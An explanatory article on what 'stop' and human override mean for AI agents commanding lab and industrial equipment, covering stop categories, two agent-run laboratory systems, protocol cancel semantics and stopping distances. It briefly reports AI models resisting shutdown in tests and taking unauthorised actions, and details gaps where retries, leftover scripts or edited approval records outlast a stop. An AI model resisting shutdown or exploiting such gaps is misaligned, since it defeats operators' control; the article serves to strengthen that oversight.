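# What "stop" and human override mean in automated physical systems, and how a site verifies them

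## What happens between a stop command and a stopped machine

A stop command is any signal from a person, a program or a safety device that is labeled "stop" or that people understand as one. Its effect depends on the design of the equipment that receives it, which may be an industrial robot, a machine tool, a chemical plant or a laboratory instrument. Some equipment stops accepting new commands but finishes the work it has already accepted. Other equipment brakes a moving part, holds the part in place under power, cuts the power to its motors, or closes a valve. These outcomes can look alike from a distance but pose different dangers to a person who then reaches in, because a motor that is holding a position can still turn, and a motor without power can let a raised load fall.

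Machinery engineers manage this ambiguity with defined classes of stop and a risk assessment for each machine. The same ambiguity arises in AI-directed operation, in which an AI system chooses or issues the commands that physical equipment carries out. The system is typically an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act, including tools that command equipment. One of those tools may be called "stop", but the name alone does not determine which of the outcomes will follow. Human override, in which a person replaces an automatic command with their own, is similarly ambiguous.

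### A robot arm, a chromatograph and a solvent line

A small hypothetical laboratory cell, with nothing unusual in it, illustrates most of the cases. A robot arm picks up sample vials and loads them into a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that pumps solvent through a packed column to separate a mixture into its components. A line with a shut-off valve carries flammable solvent to the instrument's pump and passes within the arm's reach. An AI agent sends the arm movement commands, starts the chromatograph's runs, and opens and closes the valve.

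Suppose a technician sees the arm heading for a misplaced rack and types "stop" to the agent. The chain from that command to a stopped machine runs through the agent, the supervising software that schedules the jobs, the device's controller, the drive or valve, the energy source, and finally the moving mass or the reacting material. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, shows the middle of this chain in a block diagram of a typical machine, which the Estonian Centre for Standardisation and Accreditation's *Safety of machinery* (2025) reproduces. The diagram goes from a cell controller through a data link, a programmable controller and motor control equipment to the motors, with a supply disconnecting device where the electricity comes in. The AI agent sits above the cell controller.

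If the stop acts on the agent, the agent sends no more commands, but the rest of the cell keeps running. The arm finishes its move because its controller already has the whole move. A stop in the supervising software acts one step further down the chain of control and freezes or empties the job queue. The chromatograph may still be twenty minutes into a run managed by its own controller, which requires a separate abort command.

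A stop in the robot's controller can slow the arm in an orderly way because the controller plans the path and sends target positions to the drives, the electronic units that convert the power supply into current for each motor. The stop doesn't affect the pump or the solvent valve unless someone has connected them to the controller. Downstream of the controller, a drive can stop producing torque in its motor (a function called safe torque off does this without disconnecting the power supply) and the valve can shut off the flow, but neither action affects the other.

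Opening the supply disconnecting device cuts electricity to the whole machine, but electricity is rarely the only energy present. Energy remains in the compressed air in a gripper, a loaded spring, the raised arm and the pressurised solvent line. No command acts directly on the physical process itself, so a moving arm still has momentum, a hot mixture keeps reacting, and liquid under pressure flows towards any opening.

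The upper links also add delay. An arm moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres every tenth of a second before braking begins. If the agent needs three seconds to process the technician's message and call the right tool, an arm half a metre from the rack will hit it well before the command arrives. A push-button wired to the controller or the drives bypasses the agent and the scheduling software, so it avoids their delays and errors.

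A stop at the drive can also cause problems in the software above it. The supervising software may still list the job as running, and the agent may receive only a time-out error and resend the move, which then waits for the power to return. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European text of the IEC standard, addresses one version of this problem by prohibiting automatic or unexpected restarts after the supply voltage returns, where a restart could be hazardous. It also requires stop functions to override the related start functions, but neither rule removes a stale job from a scheduler's queue.

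Someone also has to decide in advance what a machine should do when its control connection is lost. For operator stations that work by radio or infra-red, *EN 60204-1* requires automatic monitoring of the connection, and an automatic stop if the station loses control of the machine for longer than a time set in the risk assessment. A note adds that the machine may first have to go to a predetermined state so that the stop does not itself create a hazard. When the connection returns, restarting the machine still requires a deliberate action. The clause concerns wireless operator stations, so for an AI agent's connection to the supervising software, the designer of the cell has to choose whether losing the agent stops the arm, lets it finish its job, or changes nothing.

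### Normal, protective and emergency stops

Engineers sort stops partly by what triggers them. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a note from a maker of motor drives, describes a normal stop as the function that shuts the machine down in normal use. The agent issues a normal stop when it ends the day's batch. A protective stop comes from a safeguard, such as a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or a switch on a gate. If the technician's sleeve breaks a beam, the robot stops without anyone having to decide to stop it.

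*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard on emergency stops, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action initiates and that serves to avert or reduce hazards to persons, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. On this definition, a tool call by an AI agent is not an emergency stop, even if the tool has that name and acts on the same circuit.

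The emergency stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand. *EN 60204-1* requires that person to reset it at the device where the command began, and the reset must permit a restart but not cause one. If three people have pressed three buttons, the machine cannot run again until all three buttons are reset.

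ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without having to consider the consequences. This is sensible because people press these buttons in a hurry, but it means someone else must work through the consequences beforehand. That includes deciding each button's span of control, the section of machinery it governs. The default is the whole machine. A designer may choose a different span where, for example, stopping all linked machinery could create further hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, and must then make each span clear and identifiable. In the example cell, the robot's own button may stop only the arm. If a technician sees solvent dripping and presses that button, the leak will continue after the arm stops.

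An emergency stop is a complementary measure and cannot replace guards. It also does not count as a way to prevent unexpected start-up, so a person who intends to work inside the cell needs isolation, the physical disconnection of every energy source under a lock. A separate function, emergency switching off, cuts the electricity supply to the machine where the danger is electrical, such as shock. Kollmorgen calls this function Emergency Off, which can be confused with "emergency stop" on a panel.

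### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The trigger does not settle what the machine does next. For that, IEC 60204-1 has three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power:

- Stop category 0 removes power from the machine actuators immediately. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Stop category 1 is a controlled stop. The machine actuators have power while they bring the machine to rest, and lose it once the machine is at rest.
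- Stop category 2 is a controlled stop after which power remains available to the machine actuators.

"Uncontrolled" means that nothing governs the slowing down. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a drive manual, warns users to stay out of the zone of operation during the coast-down period, when the axis is still moving. Category 0 cuts power soonest but may not bring the machine to rest soonest, because a powered motor can brake a heavy load that would otherwise coast. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robot arms stay on their trajectory during a category 2 stop, and their drives stay powered afterwards. The trade magazine Control Design gives a hydraulic example, in which oil may need to keep circulating while the machine stands still.

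The word "actuator" has three meanings here. In general use it means the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, cylinder, heater or valve. ISO defines a machine actuator more narrowly, as a power mechanism that effects motion, and gives motors, solenoids and cylinders as examples. By that definition a heater is not a machine actuator, so a category 0 stop can leave it hot and switched on. *EN 60204-1* addresses this only in a note that a stop may have to end machine functions other than motion. In IEC 60204-1, "actuator" on its own means the knob or push-button that a person operates.

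An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, except where cutting power would create additional risks. In that case the machine may make a controlled stop and keep its power on, provided that something monitors the standstill and safely removes power if the standstill fails. Trade accounts tend to simplify these rules. Control Design first describes emergency stops as category 1, later assigns a fire to category 0, and rules out category 2. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, also excludes category 2 in cases of danger. A red button doesn't show which category a machine uses, so the category has to be confirmed from the machine's own documentation.

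Both standards are in force, but both may change. IEC's July catalogue entry (IEC, 2026) lists the 2016 text of IEC 60204-1 with a 2021 amendment as the current version. The European edition adopted that amendment in April 2025, and countries have until 30 April 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards. A committee draft for the seventh edition of IEC's *Safety of machinery* moved to the next stage on 13 February 2026, with a further step due on 30 November. ISO 13850 has been under periodic review since 15 October 2025. It takes its definition of an emergency stop from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, which also has a revised draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025). The category definitions above follow the 2016 text, so a site that copies them into a procedure should check them against the amended edition.

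### Safe state

A stop is a means to a safe state, in which the relevant hazard of a particular machine or process is under control. Standstill and safety often coincide, and wenglor equates them when it describes category 1 as cutting power after the machine has reached a safe state. *EN 60204-1* specifies only that power is removed "when the stop is achieved", which does not guarantee that the machine is safe.

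A cold rolling mill holds sheet metal under high tension. Control Design points out that a sudden loss of power would leave the tension in the sheet, which might then break. A category 1 stop ramps the tension down before power is removed. ISO gives magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism, and braking devices as other examples of equipment that has to keep running through an emergency stop.

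The example cell has at least two hazards, with different safe states. For a solvent leak, the safe state includes a closed valve and no source of ignition, and the position of the arm hardly matters. If the arm has pinned the technician's hand against the rack, stopping the arm and applying its brakes keeps the hand pinned, so the safe state requires that someone can move the arm away. An AI agent or a new member of staff could not carry out the instruction "Put the cell in a safe state" without knowing which hazard the speaker has in mind.

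### Five meanings of "stop"

The table shows what remains in the example cell under each of five meanings of "stop", assuming each command reaches only the device it concerns.

| Meaning of "stop" | What still moves | What stays energised | What can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new commands | The arm, until it finishes its accepted work; the chromatograph's pump; the solvent | Everything | Queued jobs, once the software accepts commands again |
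| Interrupt motion | The arm, until it has braked; the pump and the solvent | The arm's drives and controller; the pump | The interrupted move, in some designs from the point where it broke off |
| Hold position | The arm, by small corrections against its load; the pump and the solvent | The arm's motors, which produce torque; the pump | The arm, at the next command its controller accepts |
| Remove power from the arm's actuators | The arm, if it coasts or sags before brakes or friction hold it; the pump and the solvent | The robot's controller, in many designs; the pump; stored energy in air, springs and raised parts | The arm, after power returns and a start command takes effect |
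| Close the solvent valve | The arm; the pump, now without supply; liquid already past the valve | The arm; the pump; any pressure trapped in the line | The flow, when a command reopens the valve or its own air or power supply changes |

The IEC categories cover only part of this table. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop interrupts motion and then removes power, and a category 2 stop interrupts motion and may then hold position. Refusing new commands has no category because it happens in software and does not change the state of the machine actuators. Closing a process valve has no category either. A category 0 stop may still move the solvent valve if the valve shares a power supply with the machine actuators. The direction depends on the valve's fail position, which is where it goes when it loses its signal, air or power.

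IEC 60204-1 does not specify the additional requirements for machines that use potentially explosive material or work in flammable atmospheres. An arm and a valve can therefore meet every clause of the standard and still share a bench with solvent vapour, a hazard that falls under other rules.

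## Refusing new commands while accepted work continues

A software stop withdraws permission. Once it takes effect, a program somewhere above the machine's controller refuses new requests, while equipment that has already accepted work usually carries on, as the arm and the chromatograph do in the example cell. Anyone who presses such a stop needs to know which of four things it acts on:

- The agent's current turn is the stretch of reasoning and tool calls that starts with a message or an event and ends when the agent waits for the next one.
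- The agent's permission to act is a setting that software checks before it passes on a request.
- The queue holds jobs that the equipment's software has accepted but not started.
- The job on the instrument is the one that the instrument's own controller is carrying out.

A stop can act on any one of these without affecting the others. If it cancels the turn, a job the agent has already submitted stays in the queue. If it withdraws permission, the agent can still read data and make plans, and queued jobs can still run on the instrument. Emptying the queue achieves little if the agent can refill it, and aborting the job on the instrument may let the next one start.

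### An agent-run chromatograph in Toronto

An AI agent at the University of Toronto chose which samples to measure on a real liquid chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as part of a self-driving laboratory, in which software uses the results of one experiment to plan the next.

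The agent runs on a laboratory server and can't reach the instrument directly. It sends requests to a small program on the instrument's control PC, called the sidecar. The sidecar keeps a first-in, first-out queue of up to 20 runs and works alongside the vendor's chromatography software.

Server software first checks each request against the state of the emergency stop, the permission settings and the limits a researcher has approved. A backend service confirms that the sample exists and creates a record for the measurement. The sidecar then reserves the instrument and checks that the method is on an approved list, the queue has room and the instrument is available. Once the job is submitted, the system polls the instrument's status to catch a failed launch.

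The agent does not have to wait through a measurement, because a background program called the watcher polls the database for finished measurements, copies the files and starts a new agent turn. Each turn re-reads the saved state of the campaign, so the loop can survive a restart of the service. This suits a campaign that runs overnight, but it makes restarting the service an undependable way to stop one.

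The researchers tried the system on a 28-well plate containing a dye-forming reaction with six oxidants at four strengths, plus four controls. The agent submitted 11 single injections before the approval and 20 injections in the approved campaign. The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate gave the most product, and a separate analysis in the vendor's software gave the same result.

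The live campaign could not show how good the agent's choices are under a tight injection limit, because a researcher had asked for every well. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the archived data to the agent. It found the best well every time when the limit was eight or more injections, but they ran at most three replays per limit and used a single plate.

During the live campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in its main room, the shared workspace where researchers and the agent exchange messages. The software refused or deferred 12 requests:

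- three repeats of an identical call
- three submissions of wells that were already in the queue
- two attempts to start a campaign that already existed
- two conflicts over who had the instrument
- one submission to a full queue
- one injection while a researcher had the agent's execution permission switched off

In the last case, the agent posted its request in the room for the researcher to review. These refusals are good evidence that the software can reject new work, but only one tested a person's control over the agent's permission.

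Despite these refusals, the approved limits could be changed without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. An approved limit constrains an agent only if neither the agent nor anything acting for it can write to that record.

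### Four controls and a seven-minute run

Liu and colleagues list four human controls, which act on different parts of the chain.

| Control | What it changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution toggle | Withdraws permission before the agent's next state-changing action | Reading records, analysing data and preparing forms for a person to submit |
| Campaign approval | Lets the agent submit work within a stated objective, method, set of wells, injection volume and budget | After approval, submissions that need no further sign-off |
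| Stop | Cancels the agent's current turn | The injection in progress, which finishes and enters the record; the campaign, until someone abandons it |
| E-STOP | Revokes autonomous execution, refuses later submissions and freezes the watcher's wake-ups until a person releases it | The injection in progress |

The E-STOP is a strong software stop. It does not remove power from any machine actuator, so it is not an emergency stop as the machinery standards define the term.

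The measurement method on this instrument lasts 7.0 minutes. If a researcher presses the E-STOP two minutes into a run, the run continues for another five. In that time the pump delivers 3 millilitres, at 0.6 millilitres a minute. About 2 millilitres of that is acetonitrile, a flammable solvent, because the method raises its share from about 32% at two minutes to 95% at five minutes and holds it there until 6.5 minutes. The mass spectrometer's settings for the run include drying gas at 325 °C and 3,500 volts at the inlet.

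Pressing Stop at the same moment also leaves the injection running, but the wake-ups stay active. When the run ends, the watcher can find the new result and start another agent turn, in which the agent may submit the next well. The researcher has cancelled one turn and may have only five minutes before the next. To end the campaign, someone also has to abandon it or press the E-STOP. This follows from the design Liu and colleagues describe, but they used neither control during the physical campaign, so nobody has shown how the two behave on this instrument.

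The list of controls does not cover runs already waiting in the queue. If the E-STOP leaves them there, a full queue of 20 runs would keep the instrument busy for 140 minutes at seven minutes each, or five hours at the 15 minutes per injection that the researchers assumed for their replays. The agent encountered a full queue once during the campaign, so a full queue is a realistic case. The sidecar also has an abort function, but in the published description neither Stop nor the E-STOP uses it on a running injection.

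The paper's description of the toggle has a similar gap. One passage describes the toggle as controlling autonomous operation in general. Another says it grants permission to register plates and to submit single injections, and treats submissions within an approved campaign separately. A laboratory that copied the design would need to find out whether switching the toggle off halts an already approved campaign.

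Each room has its own E-STOP, enforced by a check on the laboratory server. If agents in two rooms can use the same instrument, pressing the E-STOP in one room may not affect the other. The sidecar enforces its own rules on the instrument PC, but the description of those rules covers reservations, methods, queue capacity and instrument state, not the E-STOP.

### Maintenance and stopping on a flow-chemistry robot

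RoboChem-Flex, a modular robot that runs reactions in a continuous flow of liquid, has its main software stop closer to the hardware. Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected it to an AI agent that builds and supervises optimisation campaigns, in *La Agente Óptima*. RoBridge, a program on the robot's own computer, receives every remote request. It keeps the robot in one of nine phases, such as ready, running or stopping, and refuses any request that does not fit the current phase.

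One of these phases is maintenance. Only a person with an operator's key can start or release it, and an ordinary agent key is not enough. During maintenance, RoBridge refuses new campaigns but does not mark any run as failed, and on release it restores the earlier phase. Müller and colleagues intended people to use it freely whenever they open the enclosure.

Maintenance is more limited than Toronto's E-STOP in one respect, because it can return only to idle, ready or error, and none of these phases has a campaign in progress. An operator who wants to reach into the robot during a campaign apparently has to end the campaign first. Maintenance also blocks commands without cutting power to the pumps and the sampling robot. Unless someone isolates them, a faulty drive could still injure a person with their hands in the enclosure, even though the agent's next request would be blocked.

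To end a campaign, the agent or a person sends a stop request, and the robot enters the stopping phase. RoBridge lets the current run finish, and its documentation states that nobody can speed this up. It then marks any unfinished runs as failed, with an explanatory message, and someone has to submit them again. The Toronto description does not specify what happens to the queue.

Finishing the current run takes much longer here than in Toronto. The first valid run of the campaign lasted from 16:11 to 17:08 on 24 July 2026. If someone had requested a stop two minutes into that run, pumping, irradiation and analysis would have continued for about 55 minutes.

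The campaign also shows that an experiment may depend very little on the agent's current turn. The robot was in use for 34 hours, but the agent's reasoning and tool calls took only 2 hours and 16 minutes. For most of those 34 hours, a separate program on the laboratory's computers was submitting experiments and checking their progress. A button that cancelled only the agent's turn would have had no effect during that time, because there was no turn to cancel.

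Status words can refer to different parts of the system. After one failed analysis, the optimisation campaign was "paused" while RoBridge still showed the robot as "running". Both statuses were correct, because "running" here meant that the robot was waiting for its next run.

### What a cancel request guarantees

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its specification of 25 November 2025 allows either side of a connection to cancel a request in progress by sending a notification. The specification recommends but does not require that the receiver stop processing the request, free its resources and send no response. The receiver may ignore the notification if it does not recognise the request, has already completed it or cannot cancel it.

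A cancellation notification gets no reply, so the sender does not learn whether the receiver acted on it. The sender should ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. If the tool finished its work anyway, the agent may have no record of it unless it checks the equipment separately.

The larger problem in a laboratory is that a physical job can outlast the request that started it. Suppose the example cell has a tool called "start run", which puts a job in the chromatograph's queue and reports success within a second. The MCP request is then complete, so cancelling it two minutes later has no effect, even though the chromatograph is pumping solvent. The designer has to provide a separate tool to abort the run.

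For longer operations, the same specification has an experimental feature called tasks, with its own cancel request, which the receiver has to answer. The receiver must reject the request if the task has already ended. Otherwise, it should try to stop the work, and it must mark the task as cancelled before it replies. The task stays marked as cancelled even if the work continues and finishes, so an operator who sees "cancelled" on a screen still has to look at the machine to know whether it has stopped. The protocol changes between revisions, so a site also has to check which revision its software implements.

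In ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source software for robots, a long job such as an arm movement is called an action. A client program sends a goal to an action server, which accepts or rejects it. To cancel the goal, the client sends a second request, which the server can also accept or reject. The server can also report that the goal is unknown or has already ended.

If the server accepts a cancellation request, the goal enters a "canceling" state while the server runs whatever clean-up code its programmer wrote. The goal can then end as cancelled, succeeded or aborted. ROS 2 does not define what the arm does in the meantime. It could brake, finish the current segment or return to a home position, and some motion commands do not respond to a stop until they are complete. In the Python library for ROS 2, an action server rejects every cancellation request unless its programmer has supplied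 code to accept them.

A ROS 2 client can cancel all the goals on one action server with a single request. But an arm, a gripper and a pump may each have their own server, so "cancel all" can leave two of the three running. Müller and colleagues' system is similarly divided. The agent's optimiser offers an MCP connection, while RoBridge uses a separate web interface, so cancelling an MCP request could interrupt the calculation of the next experiment but would not reach the robot.

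### Retries, schedules and credentials that outlast the stop

On 24 July 2026, the first run of the RoboChem-Flex campaign failed because its analytical instrument rejected a setting. A supervising program that the agent had started earlier submitted a duplicate run with the same invalid setting before the agent could replace the program. The agent asked RoBridge to stop the campaign, and the robot entered the stopping phase with one run queued and none in progress. The agent withheld further hardware requests until the robot returned to ready with an empty queue, and it had the campaign software changed to prevent duplicate submissions.

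The run in this case would have wasted little more than instrument time. The same sequence is more serious after a safety stop, because a retry can undo the stop without anyone deciding to restart. A program sends a request, receives an error or no answer, and sends it again. If the stop works by refusing commands, each retry fails until somebody lifts the stop, and then the next retry succeeds. The Toronto software blocked three repeated calls to prevent a runaway loop of resubmissions. Its agent is also instructed to use refusals to correct its requests, which helps when a well number is wrong but not when a person has told the agent to stop.

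A timeout is especially ambiguous because the request may or may not have taken effect. When the RoboChem-Flex campaign's optimiser failed to answer within 240 seconds, the program paused the campaign without submitting another experiment. The agent checked that there were 18 results and no pending suggestions before resuming the campaign. Checking the state of the equipment before repeating a command takes longer than retrying automatically, but it avoids running the same job twice.

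RoBridge can also restart a campaign without the agent. If an experiment fails because of a seemingly temporary fault, such as a device dropping its connection, RoBridge rebuilds the platform and starts the campaign again. It leaves the restart to a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row or is of a kind likely to recur. This is sensible for an unattended robot, but a technician who unplugs a pump to stop it could produce the same symptom as a loose cable. A site should find out how the software would respond before anyone relies on unplugging a device to stop it.

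A stopped agent may leave behind a script that still holds a valid access key, and another agent may hold its own key. On RoboChem-Flex, an administrator can revoke a key within seconds without interrupting a running campaign. Müller and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for routine administration. In an emergency, however, revoking a key prevents new requests with that key but does not stop the robot.

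The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the advice tells organisations to limit agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down. DIGIT reports that it calls for named people or groups to be responsible for what an agent does in higher-risk uses.

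For equipment, the most relevant part of the NCSC's advice is where the stop acts. Ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to a Gulf News opinion piece on AI "kill switches". Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the control must be outside the agent's reach.

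Cutting the link to the model prevents the agent from making new decisions, but a script the agent has already written can keep running. Cutting the network between the script and the equipment stops new commands from getting through. Neither measure cancels a job that the instrument has already accepted. Gulf News gives a similar hypothetical example, in which stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Cutting the network can also block the operator's abort command if that command needs the same connection.

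In the example cell, the operator should therefore first block new submissions at the program closest to the instrument, because retries, schedules and other agents all have to pass through it. The operator should then stop the background programs and revoke their credentials before emptying the queue, since a retry may otherwise refill it. Someone must decide separately what to do with the running job, and the operator should keep a working route to the instrument until then. A drill with harmless jobs can show whether the agent and its scripts have stopped.

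In an earlier publication, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. With physical equipment, the speed of the stop also matters. Gulf News cites a rule at OpenAI that, after the company's most severe monitoring alerts, relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The Toronto instrument could complete four more runs of its seven-minute method in that time. Half an hour may be reasonable for a suspicious pattern in an agent's messages, but it would be far too long for a solvent leak.

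### When it is better to let the job finish

Letting accepted work finish is often the right choice. If an agent has misread its results or is about to waste samples, the danger is its next decision, and the run in progress may be fine. Refusing further submissions deals with the problem with little disruption.

Interrupting the run can also create problems. A chromatography run stopped halfway can leave part of the sample on the column, where it may contaminate the next measurement. The last part of the Toronto method returns the solvent to its starting mixture, which prepares the column for another injection. In a flow reactor, an abrupt stop may leave reacting liquid in the tubing longer than the chemist intended.

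Letting accepted work finish saves more on some equipment than on others. A Toronto injection uses 0.2 microlitres from a well, and the agent repeated several measurements during the campaign, so aborting one would usually lose a few minutes and one injection from the budget. A RoboChem-Flex run takes about an hour and uses a fresh portion of reagents, so the argument for waiting is stronger, provided that another hour of operation is safe.

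People are more willing to use a stop that disrupts little work. Müller and colleagues make this argument for their maintenance state, which operators can apply without losing a run. If stopping always ruined a day's samples, a technician with a vague suspicion might hesitate, and the agent would keep submitting work in the meantime.

None of this applies when the running job is the hazard. If solvent is dripping from a fitting in the example cell, the chromatograph's pump will feed the leak until the run ends, even if the software refuses new jobs. If the arm is moving towards someone's hand, the move its controller has already accepted has to stop.

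## Interrupting motion under control

A controlled stop slows a moving part to rest while its motors still have power. Unlike a refusal of new commands, it acts on the move that the controller has already accepted. Suppose the technician reaches for the misplaced rack while the arm in the example cell is swinging towards it. The stop then has five stages:

1. Detection: a light beam, a contact sensor or a person registers the danger. The arm keeps its full speed.
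2. Transmission: the signal travels to the controller, along a wire or through several programs. The arm still keeps its full speed.
3. Deceleration: the controller replaces the rest of the move with a braking ramp, often along the planned path, and the motors slow the arm.
4. Standstill: the arm comes to rest, and its motors keep or lose their power depending on the stop category.
5. Program and stored moves: the program behind the move continues, waits or ends, and any moves waiting in memory stay there or disappear.

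An onlooker can see the arm slow down but not whether another move is waiting. Makers of motion equipment handle waiting moves in very different ways.

### What "stop" does to the move and the program

On a Doosan robot arm, the stop command ends the current motion but leaves the program running. Doosan Robotics' *stop(st_mode)* explains that the programmer has to call a separate exit function to end the program as well. If the next line of the program is another move, the arm can stop and then start moving again.

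The stop command has several types. Doosan Robotics' *stop (Auto Mode)* recommends a quick stop for urgent cancellations, a slow stop for ordinary changes of task, and a hold stop where the arm must keep an exact position. One version of the quick stop is labelled "Stop Category 1" but leaves the motors' torque on afterwards. A category 1 stop under IEC 60204-1 ends with the power removed, so a technician who relied on the label would wrongly expect the arm to be unpowered.

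On Schneider Electric's Lexium robots, by contrast, the StopRobotMovement method aborts the running program, which cannot then resume, according to *FB_CobotController*.

ABB's robot language, RAPID, has several stop instructions. ABB's manual section *Overview of manipulator stopping functions* describes one called Stop, which lets the arm finish its current move before stopping. StopMove halts the arm at once, but the program continues with the next instruction. EXITCYCLE halts both the arm and the program and returns the program to its beginning. In continuous mode the program then runs again, so a programmer who chose EXITCYCLE for its name could see the robot start a new cycle moments after it stopped.

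The stop command in a Kollmorgen motor drive can take effect for only an instant. Many machines send their drives a steady stream of target values over a fieldbus, an industrial control network. Kollmorgen's *DRV.STOP* warns that a new fieldbus command may immediately overwrite the stop, and advises using a controlled stop input or a disable command instead. The stop command decelerates the axis to a full stop when the drive is in position mode, but in torque mode it only sets the requested torque to zero. The motor cannot brake without torque, so a heavy axis would coast until friction stopped it.

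Sending a stop command quickly does not guarantee that motion stops quickly. tl-elliptec, a software driver for Thorlabs' Elliptec stages (small motorised mounts for optical parts), sends its stop() command ahead of everything in the queue. According to its documentation page *The stop() command*, the command ends only continuous jogging and the motors' cleaning or tuning cycles, and does not interrupt a move to a set position. The driver's documentation adds that there is no documented way to abort such a move once the driver has sent it.

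Planar Motor makes flat motor surfaces on which separate movers, called XBots, carry loads. Planar Motor's *Stop XBot Motion* describes a stop command that slows an XBot along its original path as quickly as the limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) allow. The controller then clears every stored move and reports each one as aborted. The command stops a single XBot when called with that XBot's number, or all XBots when called with 0.

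A Parker motor drive has a stop input, which an engineer can wire to a switch or a sensor. The manual entry *STOP Input* describes two modes, one that aborts the drive's program and one that lets it continue. The input is off by default, so a switch wired to it does nothing until someone enables the function. The input also has no effect when the axis is following another axis or taking step pulses from an outside controller.

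| Command | Move in progress | Program and stored moves |
|---|---|---|
| Doosan Robotics, stop | Ends | The program continues |
| Schneider Electric, StopRobotMovement | Ends | The controller aborts the program for good |
| ABB, Stop instruction | Finishes | The program stops and can continue after a restart |
| ABB, StopMove | Ends | The program continues with its next instruction |
| ABB, EXITCYCLE | Ends | The program returns to its start and may run again |
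| Kollmorgen, DRV.STOP in position mode | Ends | The next fieldbus command may restart motion |
| tl-elliptec, stop() | Finishes, if it has a set end position | The calling program continues |
| Planar Motor, stop | Ends | The controller clears all stored moves |
| Parker, stop input in mode 0 | Ends | The drive aborts the program |
| Parker, stop input in mode 1 | Ends | The program continues |

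An engineer who connects an AI agent to any of this equipment will probably give it a tool called "stop" that sends one of these commands. The tool's description should state how the command affects the move and the program, because the agent has no other dependable way to learn this. The agent also needs a way to check the result. The Elliptec driver's stop() returns no reply, so its documentation recommends reading the stage's status or position afterwards.

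### Choosing a stop mode in OPC UA

OPC UA for Robotics, a common software interface for robots from different makers, lets the caller specify the kind of stop. Its Stop method takes an argument called StopMode, for which OPC Foundation's *OperationStateMachineType Definition* lists five standard values:

- OnPath stops the program in a controlled way along the programmed path.
- EndOfCycle waits for the current production cycle to finish.
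- ProcessStop waits for a favourable point in the job, such as the end of a paint stroke.
- QuickStop slows the robot as fast as its motors allow, and the robot may leave its path.
- EndOfInstruction waits for the current instruction to finish.

Only OnPath and QuickStop interrupt the motion immediately. Each robot publishes the modes it supports, which may include manufacturer-specific ones, and may also have a configured default. OPC Foundation's *Stop Method* requires a caller that stops the whole system to send either a listed mode or 0. The value 0 presumably selects the default, so if the installer set the default to EndOfCycle, an agent that sends 0 would stop the system only at the end of the cycle.

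The robot's software can also reject the request, returning an error if the mode is invalid, the caller lacks permission, or another client has locked the method. When two programs share a robot, such a lock could let one prevent the other from stopping it. The OPC Foundation defines a separate Stop method for a task control, the part of a controller that runs a program, so the programmer also has to know whether a call stops one task or the whole system.

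OPC Foundation's *OPC UA ObjectTypes* defines two status variables that help show a robot's state after an interruption. OnPath becomes false if the robot has strayed too far from its programmed path, for example after an emergency stop. Someone then has to reposition the robot before the program can continue. InControl is true when the motors have power and are under control, and it can stay true at standstill. The interface also reports the robot's safety states, but for information only, so a program shouldn't use them to decide whether a person may enter the robot's area.

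ABB's controllers have input signals with nearly the same modes. The QuickStop mode may take the arm a few millimetres off its path and puts more stress on the mechanics than a normal stop, according to ABB's *Overview of manipulator stopping functions* (2013). None of these inputs uses the brakes or disconnects the power, and a start signal can resume the program directly. ABB states that they must not be used as safety stops. An agent can reasonably use them to end a task early, but the robot's safety circuit has to protect people.

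### How far the machine travels

A machine's stopping distance has two parts. During the delay *t* before braking begins, the machine keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance of *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a* and comes to rest after a time *v*/*a*. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) in that time. The total is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

For example, an arm might move at 1.5 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.225 metres during braking, or 0.525 metres in all. If the stop signal has to pass through networked software and the delay grows to 1.2 seconds, the same arm, with the same motors, travels 1.8 metres before braking and 2.025 metres in all.

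Braking twice as hard shortens only the braking distance. It saves about 11 centimetres in either case, a fifth of the shorter total but only about 6% of the longer one. Halving the speed halves the distance covered during the delay and cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which reduces the shorter total to 0.21 metres and the longer one to 0.96 metres. A site that can't shorten a slow chain of software therefore gains far more from limiting the arm's speed than from stronger braking.

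Real braking is gentler at the start than the formula assumes. If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to build up to full deceleration, the example arm travels about 7 centimetres further. Doosan's soft stop takes about 1.5 times as long as braking at the maximum rate, which would lengthen the example arm's braking distance from 0.225 to about 0.34 metres.

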